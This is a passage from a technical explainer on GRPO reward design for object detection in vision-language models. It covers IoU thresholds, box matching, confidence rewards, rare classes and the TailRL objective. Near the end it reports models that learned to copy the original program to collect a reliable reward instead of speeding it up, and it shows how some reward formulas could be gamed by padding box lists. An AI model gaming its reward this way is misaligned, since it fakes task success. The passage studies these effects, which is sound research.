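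Some designers reduce or withhold the reward for poor boxes. In *RS-HyRe-R1*, a system for aerial and satellite images, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) set the reward to the full IoU from 0.5 upwards, 0.8 times the IoU between 0.3 and 0.5, and zero below 0.3. The reward therefore jumps from about 0.39 at an IoU of 0.49 to 0.50 at an IoU of 0.50. These thresholds affect thin objects most. With the 10-pixel error from the earlier example, the 40-pixel-wide box still receives its full IoU, while the 12-pixel-wide box receives nothing.

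### Matching boxes to objects

If an output contains several boxes, the program has to match each one to an annotated object before it can compute the overlaps. Pairing them in list order fails when the model lists the objects in a different order from the annotations, and two perfect boxes in reverse order would both score 0.

Another method goes through the boxes in order of confidence and matches each one to the unmatched object it overlaps most. This can leave a box unmatched even when every box could have a match. Suppose two pedestrians, P and Q, stand close together. The more confident box has an IoU of 0.60 with P and 0.55 with Q, and the other box has 0.50 with P and 0 with Q. The method matches the first box to P, which leaves the second unmatched and gives a total IoU of 0.60. Matching the first box to Q and the second to P gives 1.05.

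Yu and colleagues match predicted boxes to annotated objects with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs two sets to maximize the total score. Each object can match only one box, so a second box around the same car earns nothing. On COCO, their detector reached an mAP of 31.9 with this matching and 23.5 when they compared boxes and annotations in order. In counting, the difference was at most one point.

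In *Vision-R1*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching should use labels as well as boxes. The mAP was 42.1 with boxes alone and 41.9 with both. They explain that vision-language models rarely name an object wrongly, an assumption that is weakest for rare classes. Their published formulas also count a matched box as valid whenever its IoU is high enough, whatever its label. Unless the code checks labels elsewhere, a box around the wheelchair user labelled "pedestrian" would get full credit. Yu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate reward for the correct class.

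### Adding up the boxes

After matching, the program has to turn several overlaps into one number. Suppose that an image contains three cars and one wheelchair user, and the model samples three outputs:

- A finds the three cars, each with an IoU of 0.9, and misses the wheelchair user.
- B finds the cars equally well, finds the wheelchair user with an IoU of 0.6, and adds one false box.
- C returns a single car, with an IoU of 0.95.

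The table compares two rewards and the advantages that GRPO would compute from them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU over predicted boxes | 2.7 / 3 = 0.90 | 3.3 / 5 = 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Advantage | +0.50 | −1.40 | +0.90 |
| Summed IoU minus 0.3 per false box | 2.7 | 3.3 − 0.3 = 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Advantage | +0.53 | +0.87 | −1.40 |

The mean gives C the highest score even though C misses three of the four objects, because the formula does not include missed objects. Even without its false box, B would score 3.3 / 4 ≈ 0.83, still below A, because any box with an IoU below the current mean lowers the mean. Boxes around small, unfamiliar objects are likely to have IoUs below the mean. Training on this reward would make B less likely, although it is the only output that finds the wheelchair user.

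Liu and colleagues use this mean as the overlap part of their detection reward, and the general formula of Yu and colleagues also divides by the number of predicted boxes. Neither group reports that its models began returning only one safe box. Each request in Liu and colleagues' experiments named a single category, so a box around a wheelchair user would not have been averaged with boxes around cars. The formula can still favour short lists of boxes when an image contains several objects of the requested category. It also divides by zero if the model returns no box, so images without the object need a separate rule.

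The summed reward gives B the highest score. Its charge for a false box determines how likely a box must be to be correct before it is worth adding. If a correct box would have an IoU of 0.6 and the chance of being correct is p, adding the box raises the expected reward when

0.6p > 0.3(1 − p), which means p > 1/3

With a false-alarm penalty of 1, reporting an object would raise the expected reward only if the chance of being correct exceeded 62.5%. A low penalty therefore encourages the model to report rare objects it is uncertain about, but also leads to more false alarms.

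Experiments by Yu and colleagues support the view that a detection reward must count missed objects. The team added the parts of its reward one at a time, using 10,000 COCO images. Rewards for format and IoU raised mAP from 16.1 to 18.8, and a reward for the correct class raised it to 20.2. Adding the F1 score, which also reflects missed objects, raised it to 27.6. A further penalty for missed objects raised it by only another half point.

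Zhan and colleagues replaced their recall reward with one for returning the right number of boxes. Average recall fell to 49.6, compared with 52.2 before training and 54.2 with the recall reward. However, the boxes became more accurate, and mAP still rose from 40.2 to 41.5, compared with 42.1 with the recall reward.

Sun and colleagues penalise wrong counts more heavily. Their detection reward is

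⅓ (GIoU + label accuracy + F1) × (smaller count / larger count) × (share of objects found)

where the two counts are the numbers of predicted and real boxes. Using IoU for GIoU and averaging over the matched boxes, A earns ⅓ (0.90 + 1 + 0.86) × ¾ × ¾ ≈ 0.52. B earns 0.72 and C only 0.05. But the count factor has a side effect. If the model adds a useless fourth box to A, and the program leaves that box unmatched, the factor rises from ¾ to 1 and the reward from 0.52 to 0.66. This is a calculation from the formula. The paper does not report that the model padded its lists in this way.

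### Rewarding the confidence

Because mAP ranks boxes by confidence, Liu and colleagues also reward the confidences their model outputs. A matched box with confidence c scores c, and an unmatched box scores 1 − c. They average these scores over the output and add the result to the mean IoU and the format reward.

Leaving out the format reward, an output with one useless box at confidence 0 earns 0 + 1 = 1. An output with one correct box, with an IoU of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.4, earns 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so GRPO would treat the two as equally good. This, too, follows from the formula and is not behaviour that Liu and colleagues report. The useless box would do little harm to mAP because it ranks last, but it would not find the object.

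The term also fails to teach graded confidences. If a box has a probability p of being correct, its expected confidence reward is

p·c + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)c

The expected reward grows with the confidence c when the box's probability p of being correct is above ½, and shrinks with c when p is below ½. The best confidence is therefore always 1 or 0, even for a box with a 60% chance of being correct. A squared penalty corrects this. If a matched box earns 1 − (1 − c)² and an unmatched box earns 1 − c², the expected reward is highest at c = p. Training then favors a confidence of 0.3 for a wheelchair box with a 30% chance of being correct, which preserves the ranking that mAP depends on. A useless box with confidence 0 would still earn 1 under this rule, so designers would have to subtract a constant or add a separate penalty for false boxes.

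### Thresholds that tighten during training

Zhan and colleagues add two accuracy rewards. The recall reward is the number of valid boxes divided by the number of real objects, and the precision reward is the summed IoU of the valid boxes divided by the number of predicted boxes. They then adjust each box's IoU and the recall of the whole output. Values below a lower threshold become 0, values at or above an upper threshold become 1, and those in between stay the same.

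During the first half of training, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to be valid, and the mapping's thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75. In the second half, the minimum IoU rises to 0.75 and the mapping's thresholds to 0.75 and 0.9. The mapping is meant to separate outputs whose rewards would otherwise be similar. GRPO already enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, so the mapping mainly changes which IoU differences affect the reward. In the first half, for example, boxes with IoUs of 0.76 and 0.95 both map to 1.

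Applied to the three outputs above, the formulas give these sums of recall and precision:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mapping | 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65 | 1.00 + 0.66 = 1.66 | 0.25 + 0.95 = 1.20 |
| First half of training | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 1.00 + 0.72 = 1.72 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 |
| Second half of training | 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75 | 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 |

Without the mapping, B leads A by 0.01. In the first half, A's recall of 0.75 counts as complete, so A is not penalised for missing the wheelchair user. In the second half, B's wheelchair box counts as false because its IoU is too low. Both halves therefore favour A, the output without the wheelchair user.

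Strict thresholds are also harder to reach for small objects. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways can be off by at most one-seventh of its width and still reach an IoU of 0.75. That is 5.7 pixels for a box 40 pixels wide, but only 1.7 for one 12 pixels wide. When no sampled box meets the threshold, every overlap reward is 0 and provides no training signal.

Zhan and colleagues tested the timing on Griffon-G, a vision-language model that was already good at detection. Before training, its mAP on COCO was 40.2 and its average recall 52.2:

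| Thresholds tighten | mAP | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| After a third of training | 41.5 | 54.6 |
| After half of training | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| Never | 39.9 | 56.7 |

With lenient thresholds throughout, the model found more objects but returned many poor boxes, which reduced mAP. Qwen2.5-VL, which was much weaker at detection, did best when the thresholds stayed lenient. The right thresholds therefore depend on how accurate the current model's boxes are, and rare classes may need lower ones than cars.

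The complete method improved both models. Qwen2.5-VL rose from 17.7 to 26.6 mAP on COCO, compared with 23.6 after supervised fine-tuning on the same 49,000 examples. On 13 specialised datasets, some with unusual objects, Griffon-G rose from 43.8 to 46.3, compared with 45.3 after supervised fine-tuning. Results varied by dataset, and Griffon-G's score rose from 11.7 to 17.2 on potholes but fell from 59.3 to 56.3 on pistols.

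### Format rewards

A program can compute an IoU only if it can read the coordinates, so most designers add a reward for the required format. Yu and colleagues give +1 for a correctly formatted output and −1 for any other. Zhan and colleagues give 1 only if the output follows the template and the coordinates are valid, for instance inside the image. They found that format errors were a particular problem in long lists of objects.

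When every output in a group is well formed, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. The format reward matters only when a group contains both valid and malformed outputs, and it can then hide differences in accuracy. In the earlier group of four answers with IoUs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the first three had advantages of 1.00, 0.33 and 0.33. If the last answer is malformed, Yu and colleagues' format reward makes the totals 1.8, 1.6, 1.6 and −1, and the advantages become +0.69, +0.52, +0.52 and −1.73. The best box's lead over the next two shrinks from 0.67 to 0.17, so the update mostly teaches the model to write valid output. If the model first learns the format through supervised training, more of the reward signal reflects the accuracy of the boxes.

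### Rewards for intermediate visual steps

Written reasoning worsened performance on most perception tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Sun and colleagues instead have the model list labelled boxes around relevant objects before it gives its final box. A program can verify these boxes more easily than a sentence about the scene.

For a request about one object, the reward for the steps is a weighted sum over the annotated objects. The requested object has a weight of 0.8, and the others share the remaining 0.2. A listed box adds its object's weight to the reward if its IoU is at least 0.8 and its label is similar enough to the annotation. If the request in the street image is for the wheelchair user, each of the three cars has a weight of 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.07. A list with only the three cars gets 0.2, and one with only the wheelchair user gets 0.8. B's wheelchair box would add nothing because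 its IoU is 0.6. Extra boxes in the list do not reduce the reward.

The effect depended strongly on the task. These results compare a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained with three forms of reasoning:

| Test | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Boxes as steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object (RefCOCOg) | 87.5 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| Detection on COCO (mAP) | 30.6 | 30.4 | 31.0 |
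| Counting | 65.2 | 13.4 | 81.4 |
| Mathematical diagrams | 44.3 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Finding an object the question does not name | 71.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 |

The box steps helped most with counting and diagrams, which the model had not been trained on. They made almost no difference to locating a described object. For ordinary detection, the model returns its boxes without listing steps first, so the small gain in mAP can only be an indirect effect of training on the other task. None of these tests measured rare classes.

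The steps also require annotations in the training images for the surrounding objects as well as the requested one, and they add to the response time. On one test set, the model took 4.0 seconds per request, compared with 1.0 second for the smaller model of Yu and colleagues, which answers directly.

The same experiments show that a narrow reward can harm performance on other tasks. Training on detection alone raised mAP from 15.4 to 30.6 but lowered accuracy in locating described objects from 85.1% to 51.6%. With both tasks in the reward, the model reached 30.7 mAP and 87.1% accuracy.

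### Rewards without labels

All the rewards so far compare the output with ground truth, which is scarce for rare classes. Designers can instead have another model judge the output, or they can compute a score from the image and the proposed answer alone. *GRPO-TTA* (Li, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) computes such a score with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity. It classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a car".

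Li and colleagues adapt the model separately to each test image:

1. The program makes 63 random crops of the image and keeps the views on which CLIP is most confident.
2. For each view, it takes the four most probable classes as the group of outputs.
3. Each class earns 2.5 times its similarity to the view, plus the distance between that similarity and the mean of the four.
4. A GRPO update without a KL penalty changes the part of CLIP that processes images. After classifying the image, the program restores the original parameters.

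The second part of the reward, the dispersion reward, is meant to stop the similarities from becoming nearly equal. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.7% to 74.9% with this reward and to 73.3% without it. On ten other datasets, average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 70.5%. Processing the ImageNet test images took 3 hours and 40 minutes instead of 11 minutes. Accuracy fell again when the program made too many updates per image.

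However, the reward measures similarity, not correctness. Suppose a view shows a wheelchair user and CLIP's similarities are 0.30 for "pedestrian", 0.28 for "wheelchair user", 0.22 for "cyclist" and 0.20 for "pushchair". The rewards are 0.80, 0.73, 0.58 and 0.55, and the advantages are about +1.30, +0.63, −0.82 and −1.11. The update reinforces "pedestrian", the wrong class, most strongly. The correct class can benefit if it ranks first in other views, but it gets no reward if it is not among the four candidates.

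The paper names no separate model for computing the reward. If the same CLIP model makes the predictions and computes the reward, the method cannot add knowledge of a class that CLIP does not recognise. A stronger reward model could add some of that knowledge, but its errors on rare classes would enter the reward.

### Where to put class weights

To make a rare class count more, designers might multiply every reward on an image of that class by a weight w. In GRPO this has no effect, because the group's mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor:

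(w·rᵢ − w·mean) / (w·standard deviation) = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

A weight of 10, for example, raises the mean of the earlier four rewards from 0.5 to 5 and their standard deviation from 0.3 to 3, so the advantages stay the same. The larger rewards that Lin, Chen and Qi gave rare examples in deep Q-learning would cancel in the same way. The small constant that programmers add to the denominator makes almost no difference. In versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation, the weight still scales the advantages.

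In standard GRPO, designers can change the sampling instead. If the program draws wheelchair images ten times as often, they contribute ten times as many updates, each with newly sampled outputs, but they also take ten times as much computation. Designers can avoid the extra computation by computing the advantages first and then multiplying them by the weight in the loss. The program then makes larger updates from the same few samples, so chance differences between them have more influence.

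In a mixed image, designers can weight single objects inside the reward, much as Sun and colleagues give more weight to the requested object. Such a weight does not cancel, because it changes how the outputs compare with one another. With a weight of 5 on the wheelchair user, the summed reward in the street example becomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum minus 0.3 per false box | 2.7 | 2.7 + 5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 5.4 | 0.95 |
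| Advantage | −0.17 | +1.30 | −1.13 |

Before the weighting, A had an advantage of +0.53, so training would have made it more likely even though it misses the wheelchair user. Now training makes it slightly less likely.

The weight also encourages false alarms. If a possible wheelchair box would have an IoU of 0.6 when correct, adding it now raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being correct is above 0.3 / (3 + 0.3), or 1 in 11, instead of 1 in 3. Raising the penalty for a false wheelchair box from 0.3 to 1.5 restores the 1-in-3 threshold. The model also needs training images without wheelchair users, where every wheelchair box it predicts is false and penalized.

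## Learning from inputs the model almost always gets wrong

A higher weight on a rare class helps only if the model sometimes gets that class right. GRPO learns from differences between the model's outputs, so an input the model almost always gets wrong contributes almost nothing to training. Some remedies make correct outputs more frequent, and others give more weight to the few that occur. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on mathematics or common objects rather than on rare classes. They disagree about whether this kind of training adds abilities or only makes a model give its existing good answers more often.

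### How the signal shrinks

Suppose that an input has one correct answer, to which the model gives the probability p. A small rise in that answer's logit raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. This determines how strongly each training objective pushes the logit upwards:

- Cross-entropy, the supervised loss −ln p, pushes with a strength of p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.
- Expected reward equals p if the correct answer earns 1 and every other answer 0, so its gradient is p(1 − p).
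- GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which approaches √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. This leaves a gradient of about √(p(1 − p)).

| Probability of the correct answer | Cross-entropy | Expected reward | GRPO, large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The supervised signal grows as the model gets worse, while both reinforcement learning signals shrink. At p = 0.02, the cross-entropy signal is 50 times as large as the expected-reward signal and 7 times as large as the GRPO signal. One benefit of the smaller signals is that when an annotation is wrong and the model rightly gives it a probability of only 0.02, reinforcement learning moves the model towards the error more slowly than supervised training does.

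Small groups weaken the signal further. With eight samples, the average GRPO gradient at p = 0.02 is about 0.05 instead of 0.14, because most groups contain no correct answer. The chance of such a group is (1 − p) raised to the power of the group size:

| Group size | p = 0.1 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 85% | 99% |
| 16 | 19% | 72% | 98% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 27% | 94% |
| 256 | 0% | 0.6% | 77% |

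When the reward is 0 or 1, the model learns nothing from a group of samples with no successes. If each sample has a probability p = 0.02 of success, a group needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Partial credit, such as the plain IoU, gives outputs different rewards even when all of them fail. But the model only learns the part of the task that the partial credit measures. If all the sampled boxes around a wheelchair user have the label "pedestrian", rewarding their position makes the best-placed "pedestrian" box more likely but doesn't teach the model the missing class.

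### Dropping groups and adding samples

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system for language models, samples 16 answers to each mathematics problem. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, they provide no training signal, so the system drops the problem for that step and draws new ones until the batch is full. Without this rule, the number of useful problems per batch shrinks during training, because the model solves more and more of them all 16 times. Adding the rule to four other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the five changes. The extra sampling did not lengthen training much, since the model needed fewer steps.

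The rule makes better use of each batch but does not itself produce correct answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for steering training towards problems of medium difficulty, because difficult ones rarely survive the filter. But ordinary GRPO has the same bias, because the groups the rule discards would have had advantages of zero anyway. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes giving harder problems more samples. At p = 0.02, sampling until the first correct answer takes 50 attempts on average, which requires a lot of compute but less than using large groups for every input. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of correct answers on problems the model seldom solves, which has an effect only when sampling has produced a correct answer.

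Yu, Zhang and colleagues also identified a problem with clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change the probability of an output. The limit applies to each symbol separately. With the usual margin of 0.2, a batch can raise a symbol's probability from 0.01 to at most about 0.012, while a symbol at 0.9 can rise to 1. They widened the upper margin to 0.28, and the competition score rose from 36 to 38. A symbol needs about 18 successful batches to go from 0.02 to 0.5 with the old margin and about 14 with the new one. The wider margin matters only if the program makes several updates from the same samples, because the probability ratio is still 1 at the first update.

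### Easier questions, hints and labelled answers

A curriculum starts with questions the model can sometimes answer. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025) introduced one in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* after observing what they call a "brick wall". When they trained small vision-language models on complex examples, the learning curves swung widely and the models got worse at tasks they had already mastered.

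The curriculum starts with yes-or-no questions, moves to multiple choice, and ends with free answers such as bounding boxes. When several options are correct, choosing only some of them earns a reward of 0.2. For example, the three stages might ask whether the person in a marked area uses a wheelchair, which of four descriptions fits the person, and where all the wheelchair users are. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers have identical rewards. With four options, guessing leaves about 10% of groups without a correct answer.

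Deng and colleagues tested the curriculum on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The figures are accuracy in percent, and a detected box counts as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5:

| Training | Detection, familiar data | Detection, new data | Classification, familiar data | Classification, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.2 | 52.3 | 50.2 | 77.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 94.7 |
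| With the curriculum | 90.6 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 96.6 |

Adding the curriculum to ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores by 2 to 4 points. The gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training was much larger, but some of it may be due to the learning rate, which was 20 times lower in the supervised runs. The paper does not report results for rare classes. It also gives two different figures for the starting model's detection accuracy on familiar data, 61.8% in one table and 31.8% in another.

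Hints can raise the success rate without changing the final task. If a designer includes in the request the approximate location of the wheelchair user and p rises from 0.02 to 0.3, the share of groups without a success falls from 85% to 6%. The model then learns to answer when given the hint, so the designer has to withdraw it gradually and check that performance without the hint improves as well.

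The most direct remedy is to add the annotated answer to the group of sampled answers. If all the samples fail, the annotation is the only success and receives a high advantage. This guarantees a training signal, but the annotation did not come from the model, so the update no longer estimates how to improve the model's own average reward. It works more like supervised training with a high weight, and has the same tendency to memorise a few examples. A designer can also alternate between supervised training for inputs on which every sample fails and reinforcement learning for inputs with mixed results.

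### Which images to train on

Shen and colleagues found that the choice of training data can decide whether reinforcement learning helps at all. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model once on COCO, whose requests are single words such as "car", and once on D³, the Description Detection Dataset, whose requests are full descriptions. They tested both versions on a part of COCO from which they had removed categories with more than ten boxes:

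| Training data | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| COCO | 12.6 | 48.4 | 31.9 |
| D³ | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

Training on COCO made the model worse on COCO itself, while training on the richer descriptions in D³ improved every score. Shen and colleagues suggest that complex requests force the model to develop better reasoning. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because D³ also has more complete annotations and includes descriptions of absent objects. They added one to three of these to each training request, which gives the model practice in not reporting objects that aren't there.

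COCO can still be suitable for reinforcement learning. In the Perception-R1 experiments, training on COCO with a different reward nearly doubled the mAP of a model from the same family. A dataset's value therefore seems to depend also on the reward. For a rare class, a team could try richer requests with little effort by describing existing images in more detail, for instance "a person in a wheelchair partly hidden by a parked van".

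### Ranking the parts of a reward

When a reward has several parts, GRPO can give too little weight to the one that matters for a hard input. Suppose the overlap scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05 because all the boxes are poor, while the scores for the number of boxes have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding the two scores gives the box count about five times as much influence on the update as the overlap score, even though the designers meant them to be equally important.

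*Dr. Seg* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each raw score with its rank among scores of the same kind from the last 2,048 outputs, which cover 16 training steps. If 10% of those overlap scores are at or below 0.05 and 30% are at or below 0.15, an improvement from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the ranked score from 0.10 to 0.30. The reward is the average of the ranks for overlap, object count and the position of a point inside each object.

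They combined this with a prompt that asks the model to mark the visual evidence it relies on, such as shape or material, and a reward for doing so. The results are mean IoUs of segmentation masks, in percent. RefCOCO resembles the training data, while ReasonSeg contains harder requests that require the model to infer which object is meant:

| Training | RefCOCO | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with 0-or-1 scores | 79.0 | 65.5 |
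| Raw continuous scores | 80.0 | 64.7 |
| Ranked scores | 80.1 | 65.5 |
| Evidence prompt | 79.0 | 66.1 |
| Ranked scores and evidence prompt | 80.2 | 67.8 |

Ranking alone did not help with the harder requests, but it added 1.7 points once the prompt was in place. The benefit depended on the length of the stored history, with ReasonSeg scores of 63.3 for one step, 67.8 for 16 and 65.2 for 64. The results do not separate out rare classes. Ranking also cannot help when all outputs in a group have the same raw scores, because their ranks are the same too.

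The stored scores also come from every kind of input, and most will be from common objects. All the boxes for a difficult object may therefore fall into the lowest few percent, where their ranks barely differ. A separate history for rare classes would avoid this but fill slowly.

### Giving more weight to rare successes

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective itself. Their method, TailRL, treats a continuous reward as a series of pass marks. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, let p(τ) be the probability that an output scores above τ. The ordinary and the new objective are then

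expected reward = ∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ

TailRL = ∫₀¹ ln p(τ) dτ

The logarithm weights each threshold τ by 1/p(τ), where p(τ) is the probability that a sample exceeds it. If a model exceeds an IoU of 0.3 in half of its samples and 0.8 in one sample out of 50, the weights are 2 and 50. Expected reward would give both thresholds a weight of 1. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, exceeding any threshold means getting a reward of 1, so the objective reduces to ln p, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy.

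In practice, the program divides the credit for each threshold equally among the outputs that exceed it. The earlier group of four boxes shows the difference from GRPO:

| IoU | GRPO advantage | TailRL credit | TailRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.00 | 0.6 / 3 + 0.2 / 1 = 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.6 | +0.33 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.33 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.0 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.2 |

Three boxes share the credit for IoUs up to 0.6, and the best of them also gets all the credit from 0.6 to 0.8. The gap in credit between the best box and the middle boxes is therefore as large as the gap between the middle boxes and the worst one. Under GRPO, the first gap is only a third as large as the second.

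Group size still matters, because the program can reward only the successes it samples. With 16 samples and p = 0.02, the average gradient for a 0-or-1 reward is about 0.26, compared with 0.07 for GRPO and 0.98 for cross-entropy.

In the first experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a conventional image network to draw one box around an object in ImageNet photographs, with the IoU as the reward. TailRL with 16 samples per image outperformed both GRPO and RLOO (a method that compares each output with the mean of the others) with 1,024 samples. When they computed the objective exactly over all possible boxes instead of sampling, the network matched or exceeded networks trained directly on the annotated coordinates.

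A second experiment varied the starting success rate of a model that had to find the shortest path through a maze written as text. Before reinforcement learning, between 0.01% and about 1% of the model's paths were the shortest. At the low end of that range, the model did not learn reliably with GRPO or RLOO, but it did with TailRL. The differences narrowed as the starting rate rose. The reward also gave partial credit for ending closer to the goal, so the model could learn before it found a perfect path.

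The test closest to object detection was GUI grounding, in which a vision-language model receives a screenshot and an instruction and has to click on the right element. The reward combined the click's distance from the target with bonuses for clicking inside it and for using the correct format. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, tested them on the benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro and measured pass@k, the share of inputs for which at least one of k samples is correct. TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1,024 with only 8 samples on the smaller model and 4 on the larger one. TailRL's pass@1 was also higher than GRPO's pass@1,024.

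A camera system that returns one answer per image would gain little over RLOO from the extra variety among samples, because it has no ground truth for picking the correct one. The variety is more useful when someone can check the samples, such as an annotator choosing among proposed boxes for a rare class. TailRL also gives rare successes high weight when the label is wrong. If an annotator labeled a van as a car, the occasional answer "car" receives nearly all the credit, so designers should check the labels of inputs with very low success rates before using the method.

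### New abilities or more reliable answers

Many researchers assumed that reinforcement learning lets a model discover solutions it did not have before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k. If one sample is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A hypothetical test with two inputs shows how the average score can improve while the model loses an ability:

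| | p on input A | p on input B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about mathematical images. The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

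Further tests supported their view that the training mostly concentrates probability on answers the model could already give. The starting model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. Six reinforcement learning methods produced similar results. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the starting model still had a higher pass@k at large k. In contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved more problems than its starting model at every k. This suggests using labelled examples or a stronger teacher, rather than reinforcement learning alone, when a perception model never gets a rare class right.

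Yu, Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view. They report that during training their model began to check and revise its reasoning, which it had hardly ever done at first, and they call this an entirely new mode of reasoning. But their evidence is two sample solutions, and training may only have made an existing, rare behaviour more common. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the conclusion, as its title indicates, for training that moves from easy to hard problems.

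Part of the disagreement is about how unlikely a correct answer must be before the model counts as lacking the ability. In the maze experiment, the model started with a success rate of 0.01%, so only about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts would contain a shortest path. The model had the ability as pass@k defines it, but a user would have seen almost nothing but failures. For boxes, pass@k becomes meaningless at very large k. A randomly drawn box has roughly one chance in 47,000 of overlapping the pedestrian in the earlier example well enough, so even an untrained detector would probably succeed at least once in 47,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues guarded against lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers, but a detector that outputs only coordinates gives no reasoning to check.

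The evidence from perception mostly fits the view that training makes existing knowledge more accessible. Pinto and colleagues found that their supervised model could already write excellent captions but rarely did. Shen and colleagues' model scored 13.2 at locating named celebrities before reinforcement learning on D³ and 55.0 afterwards, although D³ is an unlikely source of knowledge about particular faces. Supervised training on the same data reached 50.4, so both methods seem to have brought out knowledge from pre-training. On requests that say what an object must not have or be, reinforcement learning improved the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models by 4 to 5 points but slightly worsened the 3-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker initial abilities.

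For a rare class, the choice of method depends on how often the model's samples are correct. If several of 64 samples are correct, reinforcement learning can make those outputs more likely. If none is correct, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6% at the 95% confidence level, so more samples or partial credit may be enough. If hundreds of samples are all wrong, labelled examples are the better choice.

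### How rare outputs disappear

Training can also make a model stop giving correct answers that it used to give occasionally. In 2023, Honda and colleagues described this in image captioning, where models lost rare words from their vocabulary during reinforcement learning.

A rare correct answer can become even rarer without being penalized. Suppose a model labels a wheelchair user as "pedestrian" with a well-placed box 49% of the time, as "pedestrian" with a poorly placed box 49% of the time, and correctly 2% of the time. A group of eight sampled answers usually contains only the first two kinds. Partial credit for position then raises the logit of the first answer and lowers that of the second, while the correct answer's logit stays the same. If the two logits move by 1 each, the probability of the correct answer falls from 2% to 1.3%, and after another such shift it is about 0.5%. The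 chance that a group of eight contains the correct answer has then dropped from 15% to 4%, so training is less and less likely to sample the answer that would earn the highest reward.

The KL penalty does little to stop the policy from losing unlikely answers, because it averages over the outputs the current policy produces. If the policy drops an answer that had a probability of 0.02 and spreads that probability proportionally over the rest, the divergence is −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02. With a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty is less than 0.001. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, to match the variety of the starting model's outputs, recovered only part of the loss.

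In a more recent example from programming, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to make slow programs faster. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the new program gave wrong results. At the start, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model soon learned to copy the original program, which reliably earns a reward of 1. Even the best of 1,024 samples was then, on average, no faster than the original. With TailRL, the model made more errors but continued to find faster programs, and its average reward rose to 2.92. The counterpart in perception would be a detector that always answers "pedestrian" because this earns a moderate reward on nearly every image.

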